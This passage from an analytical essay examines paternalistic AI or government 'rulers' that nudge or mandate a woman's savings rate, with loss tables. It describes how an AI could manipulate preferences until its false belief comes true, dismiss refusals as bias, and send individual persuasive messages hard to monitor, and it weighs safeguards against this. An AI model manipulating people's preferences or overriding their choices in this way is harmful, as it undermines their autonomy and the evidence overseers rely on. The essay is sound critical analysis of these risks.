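|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 36 |
| 5% | 1 | 25 |
| 6% | 0 | 16 |
| 8% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 16 | 0 |

A nudge to 5 percent cuts her loss from 4 to 1. The ruler is badly wrong about where she should end up, but it is right about the direction, which is enough for a small step to help. At 8 percent she is no better off than when she started, and a mandate of 10 percent raises her loss to 16. But the ruler calculates that every step up to 10 is an improvement, so it will take the success of the first nudge as a reason to keep going.

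She may not have an exact best rate. Suppose her own standards settle only that it lies between 5 and 8 percent. Moving her from 4 to 5 percent then helps her wherever in that range we put the best rate. The mandate cuts her loss from 16 to 4 if the best rate is 8, but raises it from 1 to 25 if the best rate is 5, so no fact settles whether it helps her. A small correction can therefore be safe even when there is no fact about exactly where to stop.

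Planners have made much worse mistakes about welfare than this. Glaeser mentions that defenders of slavery in the American South said it protected Black people, who they claimed could not survive in a free market. Governments have also attacked homosexuality for centuries, often with paternalistic arguments. Some of the people making these arguments were presumably sincere.

### When refusal limits the damage

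Now suppose she can change the rate back to 4 percent, but the nuisance of doing so counts as a loss of 5. She thinks 4 is best, so she sees a default of 5 percent as a loss of 1, a default of 6 as a loss of 4, and a default of 7 as a loss of 9. She will therefore keep a default of 5 or 6 and reject anything from 7 up. If the ruler sets 10, she goes back to 4 and her total loss is 9, including the nuisance. That is worse than if the ruler had left her alone, but much better than the loss of 16 she would bear if she could not change the rate.

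The nuisance of changing the rate can keep her at a bad default as well as a good one. If the nuisance were greater than 36, she would stay at 10. If it were zero and she were always attentive, she would reject 6 as well, and the ruler could help her only by telling her something that changed her mind. Real workers often behave as if changing a default were a great nuisance, so the freedom to refuse may protect them less than it seems to.

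Being able to refuse also doesn't protect her if she doesn't notice that the ruler is steering her. Glaeser points out that anyone can see a tax rate, but persuasion is much harder for the public to monitor. It would be even harder to monitor if an AI sent each citizen a different message. In other cases, such as an unnecessary operation, the harm is done before she can refuse.

The ruler may also treat her refusal as another mistake. Because it believes that 10 percent is best, it sees a woman who keeps going back to 4 percent as severely biased and in need of a stronger push. A ruler that took seriously the chance that it was wrong would treat refusals as evidence about the target, especially those from people who had lived with a rate of 10 percent for a while.

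### A standard that comes true

So far, her best rate has stayed the same whatever the ruler did. But *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a large body of research showing that people's preferences change with age, circumstances and experience. Even making a choice can change them, mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. The preferences of people without a settled view, whom choice architects most want to steer, may therefore be the easiest to change.

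Suppose the ruler makes her save 10 percent for twenty years. She gets used to living modestly and comes to care more about security, until saving 10 percent is best by her own standards. The ruler's belief that 10 percent was best for her was false when it acted but has become true. The table compares this policy with some others.

| Policy | She saves | Best rate by her final standards | Loss by original standards | Loss by final standards |
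|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 4% | 6% | 4 | 4 |
| Nudge her to 6% | 6% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| Require 10% until she wants it | 10% | 10% | 16 | 0 |
| Teach her to want less in old age | 4% | 4% | 4 | 0 |

A ruler that judged policies by her final standards couldn't tell the last three apart. The last could be the cheapest, since her savings don't have to change at all. An AI could arrive at it without intending to manipulate her, by trying different policies and keeping those that made people more satisfied. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. If that happens, people's choices are no longer independent evidence of their welfare.

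Mandates may even do better than nudges on this measure. Rizzo and Whitman cite the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who argue that people are often happier with decisions they can't reverse, because they have more reason to make the best of them. Persuasion can also build its own political support. Glaeser observes that smokers tend to oppose politicians who tax or restrict cigarettes, whereas a successful campaign against smoking wins voters over. After the American government put health warnings on cigarette packs, the public gradually became more willing to tax and regulate smoking. Those warnings were true, but a persuasive campaign for a false belief could win support in the same way.

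It isn't clearly right to judge by her original standards either. Someone who reluctantly takes a music class and comes to love it hasn't been harmed. Kanwal and Tran build on work by the AI researcher Micah Carroll and colleagues, who treat a person's preferences as something an AI's actions can change. In their analysis, systems trained to imitate people favor what those people wanted at the start, systems trained on ratings favor what people think afterward, and recommender systems favor what people want right now.

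Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule under which the AI acts only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard in question. If the woman's standard might be 6 or 10 percent, the rule allows a nudge from 4 to 6 but not the mandate. If her standard might also be 4, the rule doesn't allow the nudge either. Kanwal and Tran think that in practice an AI following this rule would often have to do nothing.

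### Five constraints on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how an AI may change people, which they describe as one possible set and not a complete solution. Most of these constraints would do little to stop a ruler that sincerely pursues the wrong target.

One constraint limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The saver may have less of this conflict after twenty years, because she has lost some of her taste for spending. Another constraint requires that she not regret the outcome when she looks back with her final preferences, and she doesn't, because the ruler has changed them. A third requires that the factual errors behind her preferences not grow. This would stop the ruler from telling her that she will live to 110, but the ruler could still change her tastes without lying. A fourth requires the AI to keep people's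 options open when it is unsure what they want, which doesn't restrict this ruler because it is sure.

The remaining constraint, bounded influence, would work much better. It compares her preferences with what they would have been under some baseline policy, and limits the gap at any time and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose her best rate would have stayed at 6 percent, but the ruler's policy moves it to 7, 8, 9 and 10 in successive years. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the limit on their sum is 5, the policy breaks it in the third year, when the sum reaches 6.

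This depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor's influence in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction or discrimination. A ruler that regarded low saving as a kind of addiction could use this exception to justify its mandate, so someone other than the ruler should choose the baseline.

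### Comparing the safeguards

Other safeguards limit which actions the ruler may take, rather than how much it may change people. The most valuable ones work even when the ruler is confident but wrong.

With active choice, the ruler sets no default and asks each citizen to pick a rate. The saver picks 4 percent, so the ruler's mistake can't hurt her, but the ruler can't help her either unless it gives her information that changes her mind. But then the ruler decides how to present the information. Whitman and Rizzo ask how anyone could know when a graphic warning has made a danger vivid enough. They think that in practice planners are satisfied once people behave as the planners wanted. Active choice also takes time, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

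Citizens could instead choose their own defaults. The saver might tell the ruler to raise her rate by one point a year until she objects. She would reach 6 percent in two years, with a chance to stop at each step. Her decision to adopt the plan would also be better evidence of what she wants than a survey answer. Rizzo and Whitman point out that people can say they want to save more without giving up much, and that the way to learn whether someone wants a new method of self-control is to offer it and see if she takes it. But people who don't realize they have a problem won't ask for help, and if the ruler signs them up automatically, the plan is an ordinary default again.

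Neither of these corrects the ruler's belief that 10 percent is best. To make that possible, the ruler would have to publish what it counts as a mistake and let citizens challenge it. Someone might discover that the 10 percent figure assumes everybody lives to 100, or uses a discount factor that few people share. Publishing anonymized copies of the ruler's individual messages would also make its persuasion easier to monitor. A majority vote wouldn't be enough. Whitman and Rizzo object that even if most smokers approve of a policy against smoking, they are imposing it on the other smokers. Citizens may also find it hard to win an argument with a very capable AI, so they would probably need independent experts and AI systems of their own.

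Reversibility limits how long a mistake lasts. If the saver can leave the plan and withdraw her money after a year, she has one lean year instead of twenty. This works less well for surgery or schooling, and it doesn't help someone who no longer wants to go back. If Wilson and Gilbert are right, being able to reverse a choice may also leave people slightly less content with it, though contentment was weak evidence that the ruler had chosen well.

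The ruler could also only add options, in line with Sugden's opportunity criterion. For example, it could offer a 10 percent plan but not require it. Of the safeguards, this one requires the least knowledge of what people want. But it does little for people who overlook the new options, and it rules out mandates even when nearly everyone makes the same costly mistake.

For a decision like saving, defaults that citizens select seem best, because they can improve on a citizen's first choice while leaving her in control. When the ruler must set one rule for everybody, it matters more that citizens can challenge its definition of a mistake.

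Whitman and Rizzo also distinguish competitive help from monopolistic help. A woman who distrusts her financial adviser can hire another and compare the two, but under a single ruler she has nobody else to turn to. Similarly, Glaeser argues that divided government is harder to corrupt because several bodies have to approve a policy. Dividing the ruler's power among independent institutions would give up some efficiency but make it less likely that one wrong belief about welfare reached everyone.

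### What AI developers' principles cover

AI companies already publish principles for how their systems should behave. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, finds that current methods for putting such principles into practice lean toward preventing harm. Its list of harms, drawn from developers' frameworks and draft regulations, includes subliminal influence, deceptive persuasion and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but has no separate category for paternalism. If an AI openly and truthfully pressed someone to save 10 percent for her own good, that wouldn't clearly fall under any of the listed harms.

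Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to go further and build AI that actively helps people flourish. They recognize that this could become paternalism, especially if a system is built on hidden assumptions about the good life. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance," in which users authorize a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition," in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Under their proposal, one person could choose an AI that only follows instructions, while another could choose one that encourages long-term development. They also want many centers of oversight instead of one. These are the researchers' recommendations, not company policy.

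By this standard, a ruler that requires the woman to save 10 percent is imposing a goal on her, even if the ruler is sincere. It is less clear whether the ruler is imposing a goal if she agreed to its guidance twenty years ago and still agrees. Her goals have changed since then, partly because of the guidance, and her continued consent may also be an effect of it.
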